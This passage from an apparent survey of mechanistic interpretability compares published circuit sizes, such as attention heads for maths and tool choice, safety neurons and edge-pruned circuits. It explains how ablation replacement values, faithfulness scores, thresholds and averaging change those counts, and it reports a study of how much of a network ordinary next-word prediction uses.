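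Bair and colleagues took the five heads from a ranking that excluded a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal harms nearly everything. Removing one such head from Llama 3.1 8B lowers GSM8K accuracy from 78.5 to about 1 per cent, but it also lowers performance on the general benchmarks by 38 points and leaves the model repeating itself. Without this exclusion, a removal curve would start with a universal head and collapse at k = 1, and it would look equally steep for many unrelated tasks. Removal counts therefore need a check on other behaviours as well as a comparison with random sets of the same size.

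Even with the filter, the five heads are not enough to do mathematics. In preliminary tests, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and the model performed quite poorly. They describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. We would expect this if reading the two numbers is only one of several steps.

### Choosing a tool in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B

Language model agents act by calling tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine which tool a model names. They patched each head and MLP block individually between two requests that need different tools, and measured how much the score of the original tool's first token changed, averaged over 10 pairs of tools.

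| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 272 | 1,152 |
| Sum of all single-head effects | 73.3 | 25.8 |
| Sum for the five strongest heads | 16.1 | 1.45 |
| Share of the five strongest heads | 22% | 6% |
| Share of five heads if all were equal | 1.8% | 0.4% |

In both Gemma and Qwen, the five strongest heads have 12 or 13 times the share they would have if all heads were equal. Their share is much larger in Gemma, mainly because Qwen has four times as many heads. The models differ more clearly in how their heads compare with their MLP blocks. Gemma's strongest heads have two to three times the effect of its strongest blocks, while in Qwen the two have about the same effect.

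Wu and colleagues did not patch the five heads together, so none of these figures is a point on a cumulative curve. The joint effect of Gemma's top five heads could be well below or above 16.1.

A second experiment does patch heads jointly, one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. Copying the attention output of a single layer moved Gemma 44 per cent of the way from one tool to the other, and Qwen 41 per cent. A layer has 8 heads in Gemma and 32 in Qwen, just under 3 per cent of each model's heads. These are restoration-type results, so the copied output already contains whatever the earlier layers computed about the request. Copying the last MLP block's output moved both models about 24 per cent in the wrong direction, because that block lowers the score of whichever tool the model is about to name. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have found a complete circuit.

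### Twenty thousand neurons for safety training

The largest count of neurons comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They compared two versions of the same model. The first had learned to follow instructions from examples (supervised fine-tuning). The second was trained further on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) to make its answers less harmful. They asked how many MLP neurons it takes to transfer the second version's behaviour to the first.

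They ranked neurons by how much their activations differ between the two versions while the model writes an answer. This score measures change, and not effect on safety. The patching has to cover whole answers, so Chen and colleagues repeated it for every token:

1. Run the preference-tuned model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the supervised model on the same text with those activations overwritten.
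3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text, and start again.

A separate model then rated the finished answers, giving safer ones lower scores. The table shows the results for the top 20,000 neurons on one set of risky prompts. The last column rescales the scores so that the supervised model is at 0 per cent and the preference-tuned model is at 100 per cent.

| Model | Share of neurons | Supervised | Patched | Preference-tuned | Share of the gain |
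|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that the patch recovers over 90 per cent of the preference-tuned model's safety performance. This holds for the raw scores, since −12.6 is 93 per cent of −13.6, but that ratio includes the safety that the supervised model already had, and it depends on where the rating scale has its zero. In Gemma, the patch recovers 81 per cent of the gain from preference training. On three other sets of hostile prompts, this share ranges from 67 to 104 per cent across the three models.

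As a control, Chen and colleagues patched random sets of 20,000 neurons with the same number in each layer as the real set, and this had no visible effect on safety. So the result does not come from the number of neurons or the layers they are in.

This result depends on how the two models came to differ. The preference training learned only a scaling factor for each MLP activation and left all other weights unchanged. Any difference between the models therefore passes through MLP neurons, and patching all of them would reproduce the preference-tuned model exactly. The experiment shows that the change is concentrated in relatively few neurons, but it can't show whether safety training would work through neurons or attention heads if it were free to change both.

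The count also covers only the last stage of training. When Chen and colleagues patched the same neurons into the base model, which had no instruction training, they closed 63 to 67 per cent of the gap to the preference-tuned version. The stored activations come from an intact preference-tuned model, so they also reflect changes in the other 94 to 97 per cent of neurons. A keep-only test would probably need a larger set.

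### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

A keep-only test on single neurons gave a far smaller number, for a far simpler behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Other prompts put a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top k, set the rest to their average activations, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs.

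About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. When Arora and colleagues removed these neurons and kept the others, the preference for the right verb almost disappeared. So, unlike the five mathematics heads, this set passes both tests. The neurons still depend on the attention heads, which the researchers left intact.

As with the name circuit, each unit is a neuron at one token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a six-token prompt has about 2.75 million candidate units, and 200 of them are less than 0.01 per cent of the total. Counting each neuron only once, regardless of token position, gives a share of at most 0.04 per cent.

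More surprisingly, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons and circuits of learned features were about the same size. Many researchers regard single neurons as poor units for circuits, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a concept often involves many neurons. They train sparse autoencoders to learn features that serve as cleaner units, and earlier comparisons had found much smaller circuits with these features than with neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute that earlier gap to two choices.

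One difference is that earlier studies used the entries of an MLP block's output vector as the neuron baseline. Each of those entries sums contributions from thousands of neurons. Counting the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours distinct roles for single neurons during training, whereas nothing similar favours the axes of the output vector.

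The other was the ranking method. With integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, neurons still did somewhat worse than learned features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to RelP, which holds the non-linear parts of the model at their values for the given prompt and then needs only one backward pass. The model's neurons were the same throughout, so the larger earlier counts reflected the ranking more than the model.

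A small set of neurons can have a very large number of connections. For the same task, Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80 per cent faithfulness. Two hundred neurons have at most 19,900 pairs among them, so a much smaller set of edges ought to be possible.

For two-step questions, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, they did not draw a keep-only curve. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, 257 neurons each had an attribution of at least 0.5 per cent of the output score being traced. Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 up or down could still change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

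### Fewer than one edge in 2,500

The smallest share kept is of edges, the connections between components. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) searched CodeLlama-13B, a Meta programming model with 40 layers of 40 heads, for circuits that evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not True or False". They found one circuit for prompts that describe the task and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each kept less than 0.04 per cent of the model's edges and roughly matched the full model's performance.

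Edge Pruning gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of clean and corrupted values passed along it. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty drives most of them to 0. Because the method optimizes the edges jointly instead of ranking them by individual scores, it can account for interactions that such scores miss. It yields one circuit for each target size instead of a full curve.

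CodeLlama-13B has about 3.88 million edges, counted in the same way as for GPT-2 small, so 0.04 per cent is about 1,550 edges. That is few for a model of this size, but it puts almost no limit on the number of heads involved. A chain that passes through one head in each of the 40 layers uses 41 edges. Thirty-seven such chains with no head in common would include 1,480 of the 1,600 heads and use 1,517 edges, or 0.039 per cent of the total. A real circuit is unlikely to look like this, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

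The difference comes from the denominators, because the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. If a behaviour used a tenth of the heads in every model, with a few connections per head, its share of the edges would shrink as models got deeper.

### What one head is worth in neurons

Heads and neurons can be roughly compared by their number of weights. In GPT-2 small, a head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, for its queries, keys, values and output, for a total of 196,608. A neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,536. Leaving out the small bias terms, one head has as many weights as 128 neurons. The ten gender-bias heads therefore have as many weights as 1,280 neurons, and the 26 heads of the name circuit have the same number as 3,328 neurons.

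The number of neurons that have as many weights as one head differs between models. In Llama 2 7B, a neuron has 12,288 weights, because the MLP blocks use three matrices instead of two, and a head has about 2.1 million. The 20,000 safety neurons therefore have as many weights as 117 of the model's 1,024 heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, groups of four heads share their key and value matrices. A head has as many weights as 85 to 107 neurons, depending on how the shared weights are divided, so the five mathematics heads have between two and three times as many weights as the 200 agreement neurons.

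Edges have no weights of their own, but one can relate them to heads by counting the edges that each head touches. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and one in the last layer has 2. One per cent of the model's edges is 325, which is fewer than the outgoing edges of a single first-layer head. But 156 edges, arranged in chains, could pass through all 144 heads.

The published counts would not be comparable even if heads, neurons and connections could be converted exactly into one another, because the counts also differ in the kind of curve and in the level that counts as success. In the table, shares are fractions of all units of the same kind in the model, and "intact" marks parts that the researchers left working.

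| Work | Behaviour | Model | Count | Share | Kind of curve | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Gender bias in pronouns | GPT-2 small | 10 heads (attention weights only) | 7% | Restoration | Effect of all 144 heads |
| Vig and colleagues | Gender bias about professions | GPT-2 small | About 400 vector entries | 4% | Restoration | Total effect |
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | 26 heads | 18%, or 1.1% counted per token | Keep-only, MLP blocks intact | 87% of the logit difference |
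| Bair and colleagues | School word problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 heads | 0.5% | Removal | Accuracy falls from 78.5% to 30.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Choice of tool | Gemma 3 4B | 5 heads | 1.8% | None (sum of single effects) | 22% of the summed head effects |
| Wu and colleagues | Choice of tool | Qwen 3 4B | 5 heads | 0.4% | None (sum of single effects) | 6% of the summed head effects |
| Chen and colleagues | Safer answers after preference training | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | 20,000 neurons | 5.7%, 4.4%, 2.9% | Restoration, between two versions of a model | 102%, 97%, 81% of the gain |
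| Arora and colleagues | Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons, counted per token | Under 0.01% for six tokens | Keep-only, heads intact | Nearly 100% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Boolean expressions | CodeLlama-13B | At most about 1,550 edges | Under 0.04% | Keep-only | Roughly the full model's performance |

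## How much does the count depend on the threshold, the replacement values and the score?

Published counts come from tests that use different thresholds, replacement values for ablated components, and scores. Changing any one of these can change the count severalfold, even on the same model and prompts. Changing the threshold can also reverse which of two models looks sparser.

### When two curves cross

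Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether adversarial training gives a model smaller circuits. Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs that an attack has altered slightly to make it fail. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. One copy trained normally, while half of the other's training loss came from text whose token embeddings an attack had shifted. Both copies still chose the right name on more than 99 per cent of indirect-object prompts, so a difference in ability can't explain a difference in circuit size.

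Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges of each copy with EAP-IG, kept the top k, and set all other edges to their values on a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows the first tested size that reached each level.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

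At 512 edges, the standard model has a higher faithfulness than the other model (0.73 against 0.61), but at 1,000 edges it has a lower one (0.87 against 0.91). Its curve then almost flattens, reaching only 0.91 at 8,000 edges. A researcher who requires 70 per cent would therefore call the standard model sparser, one who requires 85 per cent would call the two equally sparse, and one who requires 95 per cent would find that the standard model needs eight times as many edges.

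The two models tie at 85 per cent, but their true counts could still differ by nearly a factor of two, because a count of 1,000 means that the crossing lies somewhere between 512 and 1,000. The eightfold gap depends on counting the first crossing. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 at 4,000. If we required the curve to stay above 95 per cent at every larger tested size, the counts would be 8,000 and 16,000, and the gap would shrink to a factor of two.

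The standard model has a larger area under the curve than the adversarially trained one, 0.87 to 0.60. Elimadi put the number of edges on a logarithmic axis, where a perfect curve would have an area of about 10.4 and the step from 1 edge to 2 has as much weight as the step from 4,000 to 8,000. The standard model's lead comes entirely from sets of fewer than 1,000 edges, many of which do worse than the corrupted run. On a linear axis, like that of the area scores in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the same published values give the adversarially trained model the larger area, about 0.96 to 0.94.

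The adversarially trained models' advantage at high levels seems fairly solid. Four of them passed Elimadi's checks for real robustness, and all four needed at most 2,000 edges to reach 95 per cent. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000. At 70 per cent, the standard model needed fewer edges in the first pair, but in the second it needed 1,000 against 512. Elimadi regards sets below 85 per cent as too unfaithful to count as circuits. All these counts come from one search per model on one set of 200 prompts, so nobody knows how much they would vary with other prompts.

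At least one comparison gives the same answer at every level tested. Elimadi also counted how many sparse autoencoder features make up a given share of the summed attribution scores. The adversarially trained model needs fewer at 50 per cent (43 against 48), 80 per cent (163 against 193) and 90 per cent (276 against 343). These counts are based on effects estimated separately for each feature, without patching the features together.

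### What each replacement value removes

Suppose a component outputs 11 when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", with the two equally common. On a "Mary" prompt, the usual replacements are:

| Replacement | Value | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the 10 that the component supplies on average |
| Mean over prompts | 10 | Whatever varies between prompts |
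| Value from a random other prompt | 9 or 11 | Any link to the current prompt |
| Value from the matched corrupted prompt | 9 | Only what differs between the two prompts |
| Optimised constant | Whichever value does least harm | Any link to the current prompt |

Replacing the output with 0 is a problem here because later components have only ever received 9 or 11, and they may respond to 0 in ways that have nothing to do with the missing name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about real components, for which zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with means as a check. The mean can cause a similar problem, since it is 10 here and this component never outputs 10. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means despite known objections, including that they can push a model outside its normal range.

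Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later components treat the prompt as a different one or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. To learn how much a component matters, researchers want the effect of deletion alone, but every ablation measures the two together.

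Their remedy is to replace the component with a constant, found by gradient descent:

a\* = the constant a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

The loss here is the distance from the full model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and the best constant is at least as good as that average. Any extra loss from zeros, means or random prompts must therefore be spoofing.

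On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, this extra damage was most of what the older methods measured. For the median head or MLP block, the optimised constant caused 11 per cent as much loss as zero, 18 per cent as much as a random prompt's value, and 33 per cent as much as the mean. The order of the components also changed. Its rank correlation with the order from matched corrupted prompts was 0.59 for zeros, 0.83 for means and 0.91 for optimised constants. So the replacement value affects which components enter a curve first, as well as how high the curve rises.

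Li and Janson then searched for the best circuits under each method. At 1,000 edges, circuits with optimised constants had 32 per cent less loss than circuits with corrupted-prompt values, 62 per cent less than with means, and 88 per cent less than with random prompts. Reaching a given loss therefore takes fewer edges with optimised constants. However, these constants are trained to bring the output close to the full model's. They can supply anything that is the same on every prompt, such as a general tendency to answer with a name, so a small circuit found this way is sufficient only when used with them.

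The choice of replacement value can also make a behaviour look more or less concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best group recovered 20 per cent of the lost probability, and groups in a range of layers that seemed unimportant recovered 7 per cent on average. When they used an optimised constant instead, the figures were 43 and 2 per cent.

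Zhang and Nanda had earlier found signs of why noise gives less clear results. In the name task, the heads that copy the answer place 58 per cent of their attention on the right name on clean prompts. Swapping the names keeps this pattern but exchanges the two names' roles, while adding noise to the repeated name splits the attention between them, 26 per cent to 21. Restoring the heads that steer the copying heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the usual scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so how much of the behaviour these heads account for depends on the type of corruption.

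The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition on every test sum, whether the replacement was zero, the mean, or a value chosen for each prompt. That test removed only selected heads, whereas keep-only tests replace nearly everything outside the kept set, which leaves much more room for spoofing. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to low-resource languages, reports more variable keep-only scores with zeros than with means. With zeros, a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the proposed circuit on several languages, although removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit.

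### Six choices in one ablation test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together specify an ablation test:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single edge, or a whole path from input to output |
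| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those where the circuit has no role |
| Direction | Corrupted values into the clean run, or the reverse |
| Set to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it |

One study compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. It then retested published circuits, starting with the 26-head circuit for choosing the right name. That circuit's published faithfulness is 87 per cent, but with other reasonable choices it scored above 100 per cent or below 0.

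Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of means lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The score also rose steadily as the mean was taken over more prompts. The circuit's discoverers specified it by edges and token positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis replaces edges at those positions. Miller and colleagues find it especially worrying that the median score on this test was well over 100 per cent.

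Two other circuits were similarly unstable. One, in a four-layer model, completes Python docstrings, and in edge tests it did much better with means than with corrupted-prompt values. The other, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With corrupted-prompt values it was right 0 per cent of the time. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values favoured a wrong answer. Replacing the whole model's activations with means gave about 33 per cent, the chance level. Miller and colleagues add that the people who found this circuit were looking for where the recall happens, not for a complete mechanism, so the low score doesn't refute them.

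A tiny transformer with a known program shows how the replacement value changes which edges a circuit needs. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. If the replacement value comes from a corrupted prompt, nothing changes because the positions are the same, and the circuit can omit the edge. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that used corrupted-prompt values, but they compared the results with a reference circuit that assumed zeros, and none of the methods fully recovered it. Once Miller and colleagues made the reference and the searches consistent, all three found the right circuit.

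They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model answer with a name at all, while using means suits one who takes that as given and asks how the model picks between names. Both counts are valid, but for different questions. They advise researchers to test edge circuits by replacing edges, test position-specific circuits at those positions, and describe the whole procedure.

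Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, follows much of this advice. The method trains a model further so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. It uses corrupted-prompt values because, with zeros, the effect of unfamiliar input could be mistaken for the loss of an important edge, a concern Senthil Kumar attributes to Miller and colleagues. Senthil Kumar also says that the edge counts don't imply that the circuits work when everything else is zero. That caution seems warranted, since under mean ablation a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma 3 1B and a 512-edge one in Llama 3.2 3B got nothing right, although a 512-edge one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 92 per cent.

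### Four scores for the same circuit

The choice of score can change a count just as much. Suppose an invented model has only three possible next tokens: "Mary", "John" and "the". One circuit keeps half of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Another keeps all of it but leaves out a head that adds 3 to the logits of both names.

| | Logits ("Mary", "John", "the") | Probability of "Mary" |
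|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4, 1, 2 | 0.84 |
| Everything ablated | 1, 1, 2 | 0.21 |
| Circuit with half the preference | 2.5, 1, 2 | 0.55 |
| Circuit without the name-boosting head | 1, −2, 2 | 0.27 |

KL divergence compares the whole set of probabilities. If p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's,

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p · ln(p / q)

It is 0 when the two agree on every token. In the next table, accuracy measures whether "Mary" ranks above "John". The other scores run from 0 per cent with everything ablated to 100 per cent for the full model.

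| Score | Half the preference | Without the name-boosting head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 50% | 100% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 53% | 8% |
| Accuracy | Correct | Correct |
| KL divergence | 78% | 11% |

With a threshold of 85 per cent, the first circuit passes only on accuracy. The second passes on accuracy and logit difference but fails badly on the other two scores, because "the" has become the most likely token. Zhang and Nanda argue that a head which boosts all names shouldn't count as part of the circuit for choosing between them, which is one of their reasons for recommending logit difference. Probability or KL divergence would be better for explaining why the model outputs a name at all.

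Accuracy is usually the easiest test to pass, because the right answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. Senthil Kumar tested a circuit of 13 edges in a coarse version of GPT-2 that treats each attention or MLP block as one component. The circuit gave the right name 96 per cent of the time but recovered only 58 per cent of the logit difference. With a target of 90 per cent, 13 edges would be enough if the score were accuracy, but too few if it were logit difference.

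Probability has a different weakness. It can't fall below zero, so it can miss heads that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment on the name task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. They flagged a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which on the negative side meant −0.027 or less. One of the two heads known to oppose the right answer scored −0.022, so it wasn't flagged, although it was when they used logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005, and neither head was flagged using probability.

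Using probability as the score can also change where a behaviour seems to take place. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks at different tokens of a factual prompt and compared the summed effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. A researcher using probability would conclude that recall is concentrated at the last subject token, while one using logit difference would conclude that it is spread almost evenly between the last and middle tokens.

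### Averages that hide the single prompts

A faithfulness of 100 per cent can be an average of prompts on which the circuit does far too little and prompts on which it does far too much. In this invented example, the circuit matches the full model's average exactly:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 150% |
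| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 400% |
| Average | 3.17 | 3.17 | 200% |

Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's gives 100 per cent, while averaging the three per-prompt ratios gives 200 per cent. On every prompt, the circuit's ratio is at least 50 percentage points away from 100 per cent. The original test of the 26-head circuit divided the averages. Arora and colleagues do the same for their neuron circuits, after subtracting the fully ablated baseline. When Miller and colleagues instead averaged the ratios for the 26-head circuit, the score was substantially higher.

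Scores varied widely across prompts whichever averaging method was used. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Those extremes are not very informative, because the ratio becomes very large whenever the full model's own logit difference is close to zero, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the second clause repeated the first of the two names than when it repeated the second, so its average score depends on the mix of these two sentence types in the test.

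Miller and colleagues suspect that such a circuit is partly tuned to balance its overshoots against its shortfalls. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average. For a cumulative curve, one could plot the share of prompts on which each set stays within, say, 20 per cent of the full model. A set that reaches 90 per cent on average may be much smaller than the set needed to reach 90 per cent on most prompts.

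### What a reported count has to include

For another researcher to check a count, its report needs to give:

- the unit, the total number of such units in the model, and whether a component counts once or once per token position;
- the kind of curve and the rule for ranking and selecting components;
- the replacement value and the prompts it came from;
- the score, what counts as 0 and 100 per cent, and whether averaging came before or after division;
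- the level, the sizes tested, and whether the curve falls below the level again at larger sizes;
- the results for random sets of the same size, and the spread across prompts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports several measures for each of its 75 circuits: the KL divergence, the average probability of the right token, how often that token is among the top one, five and ten, the accuracy when only the rest of the model is kept, and the share of edges used. It also compares each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

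Elimadi's result at 90 per cent shows how many details even a basic statement of the count needs. In an adversarially trained GPT-2 small, 1,000 of the 32,491 edges, selected by absolute EAP-IG score, restore at least 90 per cent of the average logit difference on 200 indirect-object prompts when all other edges take name-swapped values. The next smaller set tested, of 512 edges, does not reach 90 per cent.

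## How much of the network does ordinary next-word prediction need?

Nearly all the curves so far measure a choice between two answers on one narrow task. A circuit that scores "Mary" above "John" may be useless for generating the rest of the sentence. Patching in values from a corrupted prompt also preserves the grammar and setting that the two prompts share, but ordinary text has no natural partner prompt to supply such values. To reproduce everything a model predicts after an arbitrary sentence, the chosen components must supply the grammar, the topic and the general frequency of words themselves, and the score must cover the whole vocabulary. We expect this to require many more components.

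In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (May 2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues measured how much of the network ordinary next-word prediction needs in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method, s-Trace, picks s edges for each input, switches off all the others, and compares the remaining subgraph's predictions with the full model's.

### Total variation distance

The comparison uses total variation distance. If P is the full model's probability for a token and Q is the subgraph's,

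total variation distance = ½ · sum over all tokens of |P − Q|

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of three words:

| Next word | Full model | Subgraph | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| "wet" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "dark" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so the distance is half that, 0.30, which is how much probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The subgraph's top token is right but has far too high a probability, an error that accuracy would not register. Kervadec and colleagues preferred this distance to KL divergence because differences among very unlikely tokens can dominate the latter.

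### Growing a subgraph back from the last token

An edge in s-Trace is smaller than the edges counted in earlier sections. Each node is one token's vector before or after an attention or MLP step, and each edge is one of the terms summed at a node. A residual edge carries the token's own vector forward, an MLP edge carries one block's output at one token, and an attention edge carries what one head moves from one token to another. For a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 edges. All but 9,303 are attention edges, because each head has a separate edge for every pair of tokens it can connect.

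The procedure for one input is:

1. Run the model once and record the vector that each edge carries.
2. Score each edge by the sum of the absolute entries of its vector, divided by the same sum for all edges into that node. If a node receives a residual vector of size 90 and an MLP output of size 30, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25.
3. Start from the last token's final vector and add the highest-scoring edge into it. The node at the other end joins the subgraph, and the edges into that node become candidates.
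4. Keep adding the highest-scoring candidate until the subgraph has s edges.
5. Run the model again with every other edge set to zero, and compute the total variation distance.

Repeating this with increasing values of s gives a keep-only curve for that input. Kervadec and colleagues did this at 26 sizes, from 0.001 to 80 per cent of the edges, on 5,000 sequences averaging 40 words from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

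Step 2 ranks vectors by size, which does not test their causal effect. A large vector may have little effect because later components are insensitive to its direction or another vector cancels it, and a small vector may be decisive. Kervadec and colleagues chose size because it needs only one run of the model, whereas patching millions of edges one by one on thousands of inputs is impractical. Even the evaluation in step 5 takes about 66 days on a single graphics processor for one 13-billion-parameter model.

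But step 5 does test whether the chosen edges are enough. As with other curves, each result is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest set of edges that would do equally well. The bound is also specific to zero-ablation and shares its problems. As a partial check, Kervadec and colleagues removed attention edges before the softmax, so that the remaining attention weights rescaled to sum to one, and got similar results.

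### The likeliest token is cheap and the rest is expensive

The ten models have similarly shaped curves:

| Share of edges kept | What the subgraph typically recovers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Very little |
| About 0.1% | The likeliest token |
| About 1% | The top 40 to 60% of the probability mass |
| Above 1% | The rest, with about ten times as many edges needed to get well past 60% |

The "top 40 per cent" means the most likely tokens that together hold 40 per cent of the probability. Beyond the top 10 per cent, each equal increase in the share recovered multiplies the number of edges in the subgraph by roughly the same factor. Kervadec and colleagues take this as a sign that many fairly independent paths produce the rest of the distribution, although they did not patch such paths separately.

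A random subgraph that added residual and MLP edges first did worse at every size. In a removal test that kept all residual edges, zeroing the chosen edges had little effect when they made up less than 0.01 per cent of the graph, but above that size the prediction quickly broke down.

The mix of edges also changes as the subgraphs grow. The smallest subgraphs consist almost entirely of edges in the final layers. At 0.1 per cent, the first half of the network supplies about 80 per cent of the edges in Qwen3 14B, and the mix is roughly 50 per cent attention, 30 per cent residual and 20 per cent MLP. In larger subgraphs, later layers and attention supply a growing share. Kervadec and colleagues describe an early-layer core that makes a rough prediction and later attention that refines it.

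Some of this pattern follows from how the graph is built. Every path from the output back to a word passes through two edges per layer, or 64 edges in a 32-layer model. If the input has 50 tokens, close to the length used here, the graph of a model with 32 heads per layer has 1,271,053 edges. A subgraph with less than 0.005 per cent of them can't connect the output to any word, and because it grows backwards from the output, it has to consist mostly of edges in late layers. The same graph has only 4,653 MLP and residual edges, so at least 63 per cent of any subgraph with 1 per cent of the edges must be attention edges. The late layers' share also has to rise eventually, because the edges of the complete graph are spread almost evenly over the layers. The early-layer peak at 0.1 per cent is more informative, because the construction doesn't require it.

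The core is partly the same from one input to the next. In Qwen3 14B, the fifth of components used most often (individual heads or MLP blocks, for example) account for 80 per cent of the edges at this size. For two random inputs, about half of the components that appear in either core appear in both, which is far above chance.

### What 0.1 per cent of the edges amounts to

Attention edges make up over 99 per cent of the total, so the percentages mostly measure how many of those the subgraph leaves out. In the 50-token example, 0.1 per cent of the graph is 1,271 edges. With the proportions found in Qwen3 14B, these would be:

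| Type | Edges in the core | Edges in the full graph | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 636 | 1,266,400 | 0.05% |
| Residual | 381 | 3,102 | 12% |
| MLP | 254 | 1,551 | 16% |

Each MLP edge represents a whole block of thousands of neurons processing one token. MLP blocks do most of the computation on short texts. If they did two-thirds of it here, in line with their usual share of the weights, the 254 MLP edges alone would represent about a tenth of the model's computation. The 0.1 per cent share of edges therefore greatly understates the share of computation.

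Ordinary next-word prediction can also work with very few attention edges. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention edges until it used 0.22 per cent of them, and its prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. Because this training changes the model, the result does not show how many edges the original GPT-2 used.

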